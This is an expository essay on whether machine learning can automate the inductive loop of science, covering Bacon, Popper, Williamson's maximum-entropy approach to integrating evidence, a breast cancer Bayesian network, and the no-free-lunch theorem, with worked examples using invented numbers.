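# Automating the Inductive Loop of Science and the Role of Human Expertise in Machine Learning

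## The inductive loop and two views of scientific method

The inductive loop is the repeated cycle in which scientists collect data, form a hypothesis, collect more data and revise the hypothesis. Since the 1960s, artificial intelligence researchers have written programs that automate parts of this cycle, and some have aimed to automate all of it. Closing the loop means automating the entire cycle, so that an algorithm chooses each new experiment from the results of the last one without human intervention. In *The Philosophy of Science and its relation to Machine Learning* (2009), the philosopher Jon Williamson described the hope of closing the loop and observed that machine learning had so far succeeded only in combination with human expertise. Whether this is still true depends on the step of the loop and on what counts as expertise.

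### Induction and machine learning

Induction is reasoning from particular observations to a claim that goes beyond them. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who watches ten yeast cultures thrive in a sugar solution and ten others die in plain water, and induces the law that yeast need sugar to thrive. The law fits all twenty observations but is false, because some yeasts, including baker's yeast, can also grow on ethanol. Deduction is reasoning from laws and other premises to their consequences. Unlike induction, a valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true.

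The philosopher of science John Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, notes that older writers mostly used "induction" for the simplest case, inferring that all A's are B's because some are. Philosophers now use it for nearly any inference whose conclusion says more than the evidence does. This broader use suits machines better, since the rules that programs learn are rarely as simple as "all A's are B's".

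A hypothesis is a tentative claim that someone makes in order to test it. A model, in science generally, is a stand-in for the thing under study. For example, a biologist can use a set of equations for the chemistry of a cell to work out what the cell would do. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns its rule from examples, called training data, instead of having a person write the rule. Gower and colleagues describe the goal as learning a function that performs well and generalises beyond the training data. A function here is anything that takes in measurements and gives back an answer. People in the field also call the learned function a model, which is reasonable because it stands in for whatever produced the data.

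Suppose a chemist is looking for new insecticides and has tried six compounds on aphids. The numbers are invented.

| Compound | Fat solubility (score) | Molecular weight | Killed the aphids? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 210 | no |
| 2 | 1.5 | 340 | no |
| 3 | 2.2 | 290 | no |
| 4 | 3.4 | 250 | yes |
| 5 | 4.0 | 310 | yes |
| 6 | 4.6 | 280 | yes |

These six rows are the training data. Suppose a very simple learning program can only consider rules of the form "a compound kills aphids if its fat solubility is above some cut-off". Any cut-off between 2.2 and 3.4 classifies all six rows correctly, and the program picks the midpoint, 2.8. The resulting rule is what a scientist would call a hypothesis and a machine-learning researcher would call a model, and it predicts whether each untested compound will kill aphids.

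The chemist must now choose the next compound to test. One with a fat solubility of 6 would not help locate the cut-off, because every remaining candidate cut-off predicts that the aphids will die. A compound at 2.8 is much more useful. Cut-offs in the lower half of the range predict death and those in the upper half predict survival, so either result rules out half the candidates. The chemist tests a compound with a fat solubility of 2.8 and a molecular weight of 300, the aphids die, and the program lowers its cut-off to 2.5.

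Then the chemist tries a compound from a different chemical family, with a fat solubility of 4.2 and a molecular weight of 520. The rule predicts that the aphids will die, but they live. Moving the cut-off above 4.2 can't fix this, because the rule would then wrongly predict that compounds such as compound 5, which killed aphids and has a fat solubility of 4.0, are harmless. The rule needs a second condition. If the chemist lets the program use the weight column, it can find the rule "fat solubility above 2.5 and molecular weight below 415", which fits all eight results. By the standard of the previous paragraph, this compound was a poor test because all the remaining cut-offs gave the same prediction for it. But it was also the most instructive compound, because it showed that the program had been searching among the wrong kind of rule.

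Other revisions would also fit the eight results. The new family might break down inside the aphid, or the batch might have been impure. A chemist who knows that large molecules pass poorly through an insect's waxy outer layer has a reason, not found in the table, to prefer the explanation based on molecular weight.

### Bacon and inductivism

Inductivists hold that a researcher can extract laws from many observations by following a procedure definite enough to mechanise. Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, published the founding text of this view in Latin in 1620. In the preface to *The New Organon* (2005), Jonathan Bennett's modern English version, Bacon asks that the mind be "guided at every step, as though a machine were in control". An older translation, Bacon's *New Organon*, also refers to machines, asking that "the business be done as if by machinery". Bacon was thinking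 of tools like levers. He compares people who try to understand nature by intellect alone to a crowd trying to move a huge stone column with their bare hands, a plan that would be just as mad with more or stronger people.

Bacon wanted inquirers to move gradually from particulars to modest generalisations, and only at the end to the most general laws. He complained that most jump from a few particulars straight to the most general principles and then treat those as settled. He also rejected induction by mere counting, which Norton quotes him calling "puerile". He proposed instead a method of tables that set cases where a property occurs beside cases where it is absent, as the aphid table does on a small scale.

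Bacon already described much of the loop. He held that properly drawn generalisations point to new particulars to look for, and that an inquirer who finds a counterexample should amend the generalisation, whereas most people rescue it with "some frivolous distinction". By this standard, the clause about molecular weight is justified if it leads to a new prediction that the chemist can test, for instance that a lighter member of the same chemical family will kill aphids.

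Bacon's view of scientific method is encouraging for automation, because if rules guide every step, it should not matter much whether a person or a computer follows them. This conclusion goes slightly beyond Bacon, who never proposed to do without the inquirer.

### Popper and falsificationism

Karl Popper, the best-known critic of inductivism, started from an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Any inference from past cases to future ones assumes that the future will resemble the past, and experience can't establish that assumption without already relying on it. Some of Popper's contemporaries, including Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach, accepted the argument but looked for a way to keep induction. Popper rejected induction altogether. In his view, called falsificationism, scientists guess hypotheses without a mechanical method and then try to refute them.

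This works because a universal law can be refuted by observation but not proved by it. As Popper (1953) explains in *The Problem of Induction*, no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but anyone who accepts a single black swan as genuine must give up the law. So the scientist deduces predictions from the guess, preferably ones that existing theories contradict, and checks them by experiment. The theory is false if the predictions fail, but if they come true it has only survived for the time being, and Popper would not call it even probable. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) also admits that in practice no theory can be conclusively disproved, because a defender can always blame the experiment. The chemist who suspects an impure batch is doing this, and may be right.

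Popper wrote that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas" and that every discovery contains an irrational element, or a creative intuition. He considered how an idea occurs to someone a question for psychology. Taken at face value, this means a machine could deduce the consequences of a hypothesis and compare them with results, but would have no procedure to follow for generating hypotheses. Popper presented this view as a personal opinion and said that his arguments about testing did not depend on it. A machine that reliably produced good hypotheses would therefore count against his opinion but not against his account of testing. This distinction matters because philosophers disagree about whether such machines have refuted Popper.

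Popper's essay collection *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) contains a different argument that bears more directly on machines. Popper once opened a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what they were supposed to observe. Popper argued that observation requires a problem and a point of view, as does any judgement that two events are alike. He then considered an "induction machine" that learns the laws of a simple world, such as a sequence of coloured counters, from repetition. He had no doubt that people could build one, but its makers would first have to decide what its world consists of, which things in it count as similar, and what kinds of law it may look for. In making those decisions, they would have done the interpreting for it.

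The aphid program fits this description. People chose to describe compounds by fat solubility and weight, out of hundreds of possible measurements. They also decided that a dead aphid was the outcome of interest and at first restricted the program to single cut-offs, and the program then supplied the cut-off of 2.8. Popper's point therefore holds even though machines can learn, but it leaves open how much of the framework a more capable program might work out for itself.

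Norton thinks falsificationism was a rigorous answer to Hume but a bad description of science. Darwin argued for natural selection mainly by showing how many scattered facts it explained. When the US National Academy of Sciences defended evolution against modern critics, it listed pieces of evidence and showed what each one supported. Successful predictions played no real part in its case. Norton proposes that science is entirely inductive but has no universal rules of induction, and that the facts of each field justify the inferences made in it. If this is right, Bacon's hope faces another problem, because there would be no general procedure to give a machine. A program that reasons well about insecticides would need to contain, or acquire, many facts about insects and chemicals.

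### Three questions and two kinds of knowledge

Arguments about automated science tend to run three questions together:

- Could a machine, in principle, carry out the whole inductive loop?
- Has any machine done so?
- What human knowledge did the successful systems rely on?

Evidence on one of these often has little bearing on the others. Popper's remarks about the induction machine concern what is possible in principle, and no number of working systems would answer them, since a Popperian can ask who built each system's framework. Likewise, an argument that the loop can be mechanised does not produce a working system. Ross King, who led the building of some of the first machines to run experiments on their own hypotheses, is highly sympathetic to automation. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) holds that machines can already do the individual components of science and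 that the unsolved problem is joining them up, but concedes that no existing system matches a first-rate human scientist in breadth, depth or open-ended autonomy. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, is more cautious about biomedicine, reporting that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems but that the full passage from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

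The question about human knowledge is the easiest to overlook. A system might run unattended for a month and still depend on decades of chemical knowledge that people had written into it. Another might contain almost no chemical knowledge but need a technician every hour because its robot arm jams. Counting the people present would make the second system seem more dependent on human knowledge, when in fact the first is.

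Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject under study, such as the fact about the waxy layer of insects. Skill in machine learning doesn't require domain knowledge, and it carries over from aphids to house prices with little change. A person with this skill knows that a rule with enough conditions can fit any eight results perfectly and then fail on the ninth. To guard against this, they usually hold back some of the results while the program learns and use them afterwards to check the rule.

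DENDRAL, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s, shows the two working together. It inferred the structure of molecules from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts the fragments of a molecule by mass. Its developers included the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the chemist Carl Djerassi and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. King draws the standard lesson that general methods of inference were not enough and the program also needed extensive, explicit knowledge of its field. Such knowledge, when people write it into a program in a form the program can use, is called background knowledge.

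Williamson's observation that machine learning needed human expertise can therefore stop being true in more than one way. Programs might stop needing subject experts but need more machine learning experts, in which case the work has moved to different people and less of it has been automated than it seems. Or programs might learn about the subject from sources such as published papers, in which case the knowledge still comes from humans, although no expert supplied it directly.

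These distinctions have become pressing in 2026 because systems that propose and test hypotheses have reached the leading journals. In *The AI scientist arrives*, Ying (2026) counts three landmark papers on autonomous research systems in *Nature* this year, including one on a system that goes from a hypothesis to a peer-reviewed manuscript. In September, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a system that forms hypotheses about yeast, designs the experiments and interprets the results. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes the human intervention as minimal. In their review *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and running experiments, but they expect human researchers to remain central to framing the problems and judging the results.

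## Williamson's account of hypothesis choice and evidence

Williamson's observation that machine learning had succeeded only alongside human expertise is one step in a longer argument, which he began in 2004 and extended in 2009. The argument starts from the resemblance between a scientist choosing among hypotheses that might account for some evidence and a program choosing a model from a class, given some data, which machine learning researchers call model selection. Picking a cut-off for the aphid data is an instance of both, and both require weighing how well a rule fits against how simple it is. Williamson (2004), in *A Dynamic Interaction Between Machine Learning and the Philosophy of Science*, attributes many of the exchanges between the two fields to this analogy.

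In the 2009 chapter, Williamson uses the word "systematising" for what scientists and learning programs both do. The more familiar words "abduction" and "discovery" don't fit. "Abduction" usually means inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence, but many learned models predict well without explaining anything. The first aphid rule, for example, doesn't explain why fat-soluble compounds kill. "Discovery" implies that the hypothesis is true, but scientists and programs often settle on false ones, and they do the same kind of work either way.

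### One field or two

Kevin Korb drew a stronger conclusion from the analogy. In a passage that Williamson quotes, he wrote of "the fundamental identity between the two disciplines" and predicted that machine learning and the philosophy of scientific method would coalesce. He compared philosophers' search for the scientific method with meta-learning, in which a program learns which learning methods suit which problems. He also noted that both fields need to explain why simpler theories are better and what science gains from terms for things nobody observes directly. Korb and the philosopher Hilan Bensusan were the guest editors of a special issue of *Minds and Machines*, "Machine Learning as Experimental Philosophy of Science", which they announced on the premise that the two fields share many underlying problems.

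If Korb is right, a complete theory of machine learning would also be a complete theory of how to do science, and a program could follow it. Williamson rejects merging the two fields for two reasons. First, each covers topics the other does not. Philosophers of science also argue about the foundations of quantum mechanics and whether theories describe reality or merely predict, while machine learning researchers also work on robot navigation and sentence parsing. Second, the fields have different aims. Philosophers want to understand how scientists reason and how they ought to, and will accept a slow method if its conclusions are reliable. Machine learning researchers want methods that run on a computer, and will accept a worse answer if the computer can find it in a reasonable time.

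The point about subject matter only slightly weakens Korb's prediction, which concerned the philosophy of scientific method and not topics such as quantum mechanics. The difference in aims is more serious, because an ideal of reasoning that no computer could carry out might still be good philosophy but would be useless as machine learning.

Bensusan (2000), in *Is machine learning experimental philosophy of science?*, compared machine learning with philosophy of science on scientific method, simplicity, theoretical terms and realism, and ended by stressing their differences. He saw a case for "an affair" between them rather than a merger. Williamson agrees, and borrows the term "dynamic interaction" from Donald Gillies and Yuxin Zheng. In a dynamic interaction, two fields stay independent, both benefit, and the main direction of influence eventually reverses. For example, philosophers of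 the 1920s who treated science as applied logic influenced the logic-based learning programs of the 1960s. The influence reversed when programs began to produce scientific hypotheses, which gave philosophers something new to argue about. Williamson thinks that merging the research institutes of two such fields would harm both.

### What automated discovery showed

Inductivists and falsificationists disagree about where hypotheses come from, so a program that extracts good hypotheses from data looks like evidence for inductivism. Gillies drew this conclusion from GOLEM, a program that learned a rule about protein structure. In 2004 Williamson noted that falsificationists were still sceptical, but he thought that further successes "may dampen their ardour".

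The 2009 chapter is more guarded. There were more successes by then, including a neural network that helped chemists develop the insecticide spinetoram, and Williamson accepts that such cases revive inductivism as a serious position. But the programs worked with experts, so the successes support the claim that a machine and an expert together can get good hypotheses out of data. Bacon's view needs the stronger claim that following the procedure is enough. A machine that closed the loop without an expert would be evidence for that claim, but Williamson describes such a machine as a hope.

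Popper's defenders don't think that even this would settle the matter. David Miller, a philosopher who worked closely with Popper, holds that any rule for generating conjectures is itself a conjecture, and concludes in *Machine Guessing I* that work in artificial intelligence does nothing to upset Popper's philosophy. Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini's *Machine Learning from Examples* examines a fairly representative class of learning programs, finds nothing in them that would justify an inductive generalisation, and offers a deductive analysis instead. Buchholz and Raidl (2022) go further in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* and argue that falsification is central to machine learning's own method. A neural network in training makes predictions, compares them with the right answers and changes when they are wrong, which is at least reminiscent of Popper.

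These objections address a different question from Williamson's caveat. Datteri and colleagues, like Miller, ask whether anything justifies the step from data to hypothesis, and their answer would be the same if no expert had been involved. Williamson is describing the successes up to 2009, and a later machine could overturn his observation. Someone could accept all of Miller's argument and still expect machines to replace scientists, since Miller holds that scientists are guessing too.

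### A third view of method

Williamson agrees with inductivists that scientists base their theories on evidence, but he holds that this evidence is of many kinds, much of it qualitative, and that no single table contains it. He is closer to Popper in holding that scientists then revise their theories in light of tests aimed at particular weak points.

The fact about insects' waxy outer layer, which helped the chemist choose between explanations that fitted the aphid table equally well, is qualitative evidence, and medicine has far more evidence of this kind. Williamson (2017), in *Models in Systems Medicine*, lists the usual sources of evidence about the body's mechanisms, including the physiological literature, individual case reports, imaging, autopsies, simulations and expert knowledge. Systems medicine tries to improve treatment by combining large datasets on patients' genes, proteins,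 symptoms and circumstances. Its researchers typically build a "fingerprint" model from each dataset and then try to combine the fingerprints into one "handprint" model. Williamson complains that they do this case by case, "using ingenuity to paper over the cracks", and that they tend to assume that "if it's not a dataset then it's not evidence". The models leave out some knowledge of mechanisms and include some through the modeller's intuition. He thinks this can work in a small study, but a large project has too much of this evidence for anyone to weigh by intuition.

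If theories rest on such a mixture, science is hard to automate, because learning programs have mostly taken tables as input. In the 2009 chapter, Williamson treats this difficulty as a research problem and thinks it is too quick to conclude that no machine could do science. He calls the problem evidence integration, which means building one model from all the available evidence. He expected it to be the next area where philosophy and machine learning would help each other.

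### Three norms and maximum entropy

Williamson's proposal for evidence integration comes from a theory of rational belief called objective Bayesianism. Bayesians treat probabilities as strengths of belief. Subjective Bayesians allow two people with the same evidence to start from quite different beliefs, whereas objective Bayesians think the evidence should largely settle what to believe. Williamson states the theory as three norms:

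- **Probability:** strengths of belief should obey the laws of probability. They lie between 0 and 1, and the belief that one or other of two incompatible things is true equals the sum of the beliefs in each.
- **Calibration:** beliefs should fit the evidence. In particular, they should match known frequencies. Someone who knows only that 26% of such patients relapse should believe to degree 0.26 that the next one will.
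- **Equivocation:** where the evidence leaves beliefs open, they should be as even as possible between the basic possibilities, which are the most specific states of affairs that the person can express.

Williamson defends the norms by imagining someone who acts or bets on their beliefs. Anyone who breaks the probability norm can face a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Following all three norms minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

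The equivocation norm needs a measure of evenness, and the usual one is entropy. If P gives each basic possibility ω a probability P(ω), its entropy is

H(P) = −∑ P(ω) log P(ω)

where the sum runs over all the basic possibilities. For a fair coin, using natural logarithms, this comes to 0.69. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten it is 0.33, and for a coin that always lands heads it is 0. The maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957, is to take all the probability functions that fit the evidence and adopt the one with the highest entropy.

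Williamson's account is somewhat like Bacon's machine. When the evidence consists of consistent datasets, exactly one probability function has the highest entropy, so two people who feed in the same data must get the same answer. Any judgement has to come earlier, when someone decides what the possibilities are and how to turn evidence into constraints on P.

### A worked example

Suppose one dataset records the grade of each patient's tumour, meaning how abnormal its cells look, and whether the cancer came back. Another records the grade and whether the tumour carries a certain genetic marker. No dataset records both the marker and recurrence. A doctor whose patient has the marker wants to know how likely the cancer is to return.

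A stands for recurrence, B for a high-grade tumour and C for the marker, and P(A|B) is the probability of A among patients with B. The numbers are invented: P(B) = 0.4, P(A|B) = 0.5, P(A|not B) = 0.1, P(C|B) = 0.9 and P(C|not B) = 0.2.

The data determine the overall risk of recurrence, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, but not the risk for patients with the marker. Among 1,000 patients, the number with both the marker and a recurrence could be anywhere between the two extremes in the last columns of this table.

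| | Patients | Recurrence | Marker | Both, under maximum entropy | Fewest possible | Most possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High grade | 400 | 200 | 360 | 180 | 160 | 200 |
| Lower grade | 600 | 60 | 120 | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 480 | 192 | 160 | 260 |

Since 480 patients have the marker, the data allow P(A|C) to be anything from 160/480 (33%) to 260/480 (54%). Maximizing entropy gives a single value in this range by making the marker and recurrence independent within each grade. Half of the 400 high-grade patients relapse, so half of the 360 with the marker are taken to relapse too, which is 180 patients. The remaining patients with the marker add 12 relapses, so P(A|C) = 192/480 = 0.40.

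Independence has the highest entropy because it spreads the patients most evenly across the four basic possibilities within the high-grade group. The shares are 45%, 5%, 45% and 5%, with an entropy of 1.02. If all 200 patients who relapsed had the marker, the shares would be 50%, 0%, 40% and 10%, and the entropy would fall to 0.94.

Landes and Williamson (2022), in *Objective Bayesian Nets for Integrating Consistent Datasets*, prove the general rule. If two datasets overlap in B, and each measures something that the other doesn't, the function with maximum entropy is

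P(A, B, C) = P(B) × P(A|B) × P(C|B)

and every factor on the right can come straight from one of the datasets. The marker then matters only as a sign of grade. It raises the probability of a high-grade tumour from 40% to 75%, and this takes the risk of recurrence from 26% to 40%.

Nobody has established that the marker and recurrence are independent within a grade. Williamson admits that the true chances may not have the independences that maximum entropy produces, and defends the method as the best use of data that contain no information about them. The answer of 40% is therefore justified only if nobody knows more about how the marker and recurrence are related. A biologist who knew that the marker helps cancer cells migrate would have a reason to go above 40%, and neither dataset contains that knowledge.

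### The breast cancer network

With only three yes-or-no variables, a person can do the calculation by hand. With thirty, there are over a billion combinations, and a computer can't simply search for the best way to spread probability over them. Landes and Williamson acknowledge that no method will be fast in every large case, unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are false. The practical solution is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables without looping back, together with a table of probabilities for each variable given those that point to it. In the example, arrows would run from B to A and from B to C, and five numbers would give the probabilities of all eight combinations. The reduction in numbers needed grows quickly when there are many variables and few arrows. An objective Bayesian net is a network that represents the maximum entropy function.

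Williamson and a group of cancer researchers built an objective Bayesian net for breast cancer. In *Objective bayesian nets for systems modelling and prognosis in breast cancer* (2008), Sylvia Nagl, Matt Williams and Williamson start from the principle that treatment decisions should rest on all the available evidence, including expert knowledge, patient databases, molecular data and published papers. A workshop paper by Nagl, Williams and colleagues, *Objective Bayesian Nets for Integrating Cancer Knowledge* (2006), describes how they put a network together.

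Doctors already had formulas for estimating a patient's prognosis from the size and grade of the tumour and the number of lymph nodes it had reached. One came from SEER, an American cancer database, and used data from over three million people. The formulas gave good estimates for whole populations, but it was very hard to add later discoveries to them, such as the importance of HER-2neu, a protein found on the surface of more aggressive tumours.

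Nagl and colleagues wanted to add information about chromosomes. Tumour cells often gain or lose long stretches of DNA, and researchers had compiled databases of these changes. The clinical records in SEER contained no such information. The problem has the same shape as the worked example, with many more variables, and the group solved it in a similar way:

1. They used standard software to learn one Bayesian network from the clinical database and another from a molecular database called Progenetix.
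2. They took a further molecular dataset and a published study of breast tumours, which between them showed how three particular variables go together. Two were clinical: whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and whether the tumour had hormone receptors. The third was molecular, the gain or loss of a stretch of chromosome 22 called 22q12.
3. They used these three variables to join the networks.

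A user can then enter what is known about a patient and get new probabilities for everything else. Entering that a patient's lymph nodes contain cancer updates the probabilities of the various chromosome changes. Entering a pattern of chromosome changes gives probabilities for the tumour's size, grade and receptor status, and for whether it has spread to the lymph nodes. The group also suggested that doctors in hospitals without advanced scanners might use the network to estimate from genetic data how likely a scan would be to find distant spread.

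The main advantage is that this saves time. Breast cancer can return ten years or more after treatment, so a study that links a new marker directly to recurrence takes at least that long. A study that links the marker to lymph nodes or hormone receptors can finish soon after surgery. The network then connects the marker to long-term outcome data that other researchers have already collected.

The workshop paper offers the network as a demonstration and reports no comparison between its predictions and the outcomes of patients for whom every variable was recorded. Such a comparison would matter because the network links chromosomes to survival only through the three linking variables. If losing a piece of chromosome made a tumour resistant to drugs without affecting lymph nodes or receptors, the network would miss the effect. For the paper, Nagl and colleagues also used only quantitative sources,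 two kinds of database and figures from the literature, and so did not include the qualitative evidence that makes the third view a challenge for automation.

### What people supplied

Much of the work on the breast cancer network was automatic. The software found the arrows within each part, and the principle of maximum entropy determined how to fill the gaps. But people chose the variables, found a study that could connect the two networks, and told the software to keep the linking variables at the top.

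The choice of variables affects the probabilities, because the equivocation norm spreads belief over whatever possibilities the variables define. Pathologists score a tumour's grade from 1 to 3. With no evidence, the norm gives grade 3 a probability of one third. If someone had recorded only "grade 3" or "lower", the probability would be one half, although nothing about the tumour or the evidence has changed. Good data soon outweigh this starting point for any variable that people have measured. The effect remains where data are thin, which is where maximum entropy has the most influence on the probabilities. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues more generally that machine learning always needs conceptual or theoretical resources to get inference started, and that the idea of theory-free learning from data has damaged the science that relies on it.

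People also have to decide how far to trust the data. Landes and Williamson give an example in which three datasets can't all be right, even though they agree on every variable they share. In terms of 100 patients and three traits, X, Y and Z, 65 patients have X in every dataset that measures it, and likewise 88 have Y and 71 have Z. One dataset has 11 patients who lack both Y and Z. Another has only 2 who lack both X and Y, so at least 9 of the 11 must have X and lack Z. The remaining dataset has only one such patient, so no population could have produced all three.

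For such cases, Williamson recommends treating each dataset's frequencies as estimates with a margin of error, and widening the margins until the datasets are compatible. Someone must then decide how wide the margins may be. With ten datasets and 90% confidence in each, we should expect one of them to miss the truth. But very wide margins can leave a person with the same even spread of belief they would have with no data. Williamson prefers to start from the observed frequencies and widen only as far as consistency requires. He gives reasons for this, but it is a judgement about how to weigh boldness against caution, which can't be settled by maximum entropy.

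Learning causal relations from data requires more human help than learning probabilities. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks on the assumption that each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. He also assumed that, once someone knows a variable's direct causes, only its effects give further information about it. Researchers later wrote programs to find the network that best fits a dataset and interpret its arrows as causes. In 2004 Williamson objected that philosophers had many counterexamples to Pearl's second assumption and that it often fails. He argued that Bayesian networks still work well because they are the best model for someone with limited knowledge, even when they misrepresent the physical world. He therefore proposed that people first build a network from the causal knowledge they have, and that a learning program refine it once there are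 enough data.

By 2017 Williamson's requirements had become stricter. Two variables can be associated without one causing the other, because of biased measurement, because both happen to be rising over time, or because they overlap in meaning, as a tumour's diameter and volume do. Establishing causation in medicine normally takes evidence of a mechanism as well as an association. Williamson proposed labelling every arrow in a network to distinguish causal links from the rest, and using knowledge of mechanisms to rule some arrows out. For example, if A only ever happens after B, no chain of causal arrows may run from A to B. He concedes that this makes causal discovery harder to automate than the approach he criticises, because somebody has to evaluate the whole range of evidence about mechanisms, a step he describes as "not readily automated".

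The breast cancer project shows this step in practice. The network linked 22q12 to the lymph nodes. The researchers looked up the genes in that region whose function was known and found KREMEN1, which makes a protein that helps block a signal promoting cell movement. Losing the region might therefore let cancer cells migrate, which would explain the link. The program found a correlation, and people who knew the biology used it to form a causal hypothesis. They also named eight candidate genes elsewhere in the genome, but the workshop paper ends before any experiment.

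Williamson's later work, as listed by the University of Kent, includes a 2018 handbook on evaluating evidence of mechanisms in medicine, written with nine colleagues, and a 2021 article that applies his two-part requirement for causal claims to explainable AI. The handbook gives some support to his earlier point about hasty conclusions, because if experts can write down principles and procedures for judging this kind of evidence, a machine may be able to do part of the judging.

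In 2017, Williamson thought it hard to turn a textbook diagram of a mechanism into something a causal network could use, and looked to standardised biological notations that computers could read. Language models can now read the diagram, the surrounding paper and the case reports in ordinary English. A language model could plausibly extract a constraint such as "this mutation appears only after the tumour has formed" and pass it to a program that builds causal networks. Machines could therefore use the qualitative evidence that the handprint models left out, which wasn't practical in 2009.

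Weighing evidence is a separate task from reading it. Ten papers may repeat the result of one early experiment, and a program that counts them as ten findings would break the calibration norm, however well it had read them. A language model's ability to summarise a literature is therefore weak evidence that it can integrate one. A better test would be to give a system and a panel of experts the same mixed evidence, ask both which causal claims it establishes, and check whose answers agree better with later trials.

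Even a system that passed could not learn everything it needs from the literature. In the worked example, if no one has recorded the marker and recurrence in the same patients, the literature may contain hints about the mechanism, but narrowing the range of 33% to 54% with any confidence would take new data.

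## Why a learning program needs assumptions, and whether an expert must supply them

New data help a program only if it already assumes something about how the cases it has seen relate to the cases it hasn't. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for this claim in several ways since the eighteenth century, and people often take it to mean that machine learning will always need human experts. That conclusion also requires that a human expert supply the assumptions, which is much harder to defend.

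### Hume's problem in a learning program

Hume's argument against induction applies directly to learning programs, which have to rely on the assumption that new cases will resemble their training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, present the argument as a dilemma about how to show that a learning method works. Logic alone can't prove it, because a world in which the method fails involves no contradiction. Appealing to experience is circular, as Hume pointed out, because it already assumes that new cases will resemble past ones.

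Assuming that the future will resemble the past isn't enough to tell a program what to predict. As Ratti explains in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, tomorrow could resemble today in indefinitely many ways. Ratti's example is a program that has to tell French bulldogs from Boston terriers by height and weight. If every possible rule is allowed, the program can't settle on one by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the dogs already measured, because many rules tie for the fewest mistakes and disagree about the next dog. One such rule memorises the measured dogs and calls every other dog a terrier.

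Somebody has to exclude or rank some rules in advance for a program to make a prediction. Machine learning researchers call these restrictions and preferences the program's inductive bias, where "bias" doesn't imply unfairness. The aphid program's inductive bias was its restriction to single cut-offs and its instruction to pick the midpoint.

### Putnam's argument against a universal method

A program might escape the problem if its inductive bias were broad enough to exclude nothing worth learning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on a formal logic that would fix how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis, and in 1963 Hilary Putnam set out to prove that no such project could succeed. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Putnam required a universal method to eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate. He also required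 that a computer be able to carry it out, since otherwise nobody could use it, and no method can meet both requirements.

For any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next digit, we can build a string that defeats it. At each step, we run the program and write down whichever digit it rates as less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. Suppose the program bets on whichever digit has been more common so far, and rates both at 50% when they are level. The string is then 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The pattern is simple, but the program never rates the right digit above 50%. A cleverer program only leads to a more complicated string. A computer can follow this procedure, so the string is the kind of pattern the program was supposed to learn, and some other program could predict it perfectly.

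So every method of prediction will miss some learnable patterns. How strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis therefore depends partly on which method someone chose before any evidence came in.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s by taking averages. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and two possible answers, and every rule that assigns answers to inputs counts equally. Pick any training data that leave some inputs out. Then every learning program has an average error of exactly one half on the inputs left out, which is no better than tossing a coin. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes this as

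E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

where d is the training data, A and B are any two learning programs, and Φ is the error on inputs outside d. The theorem ignores inputs that are in d, since a program can simply memorise those. It also assumes a symmetric way of scoring, such as counting mistakes.

The theorem is easy to check by hand on a small case. Suppose the chemist records only three yes-or-no facts about each compound, which gives eight kinds of compound, and has tested five of them. The test results are made up for this example.

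| Compound | Fat-soluble? | Heavy? | Contains chlorine? | Killed the aphids? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | not tested |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | not tested |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | not tested |

Of the 256 ways to label all eight kinds of compound, eight agree with the five results, because each of the three untested compounds might or might not kill. Three programs make different predictions for these compounds, numbered 6, 7 and 8. One uses the solubility rule, that fat-soluble compounds kill. Another uses the solubility-and-weight rule, that fat-soluble compounds kill unless they are heavy. The third, the contrary program, predicts the opposite of the solubility rule for each untested compound. This table shows how many of the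 three predictions each program would get right.

| What 6, 7 and 8 really do | Solubility (no, yes, yes) | Solubility and weight (no, no, no) | Contrary (yes, no, no) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no, no, no | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| yes, no, no | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
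| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No other program could do better on average. Whatever a program predicts, one of the eight labellings makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right and one makes none right, so the average number of correct predictions is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0) / 8 = 1.5.

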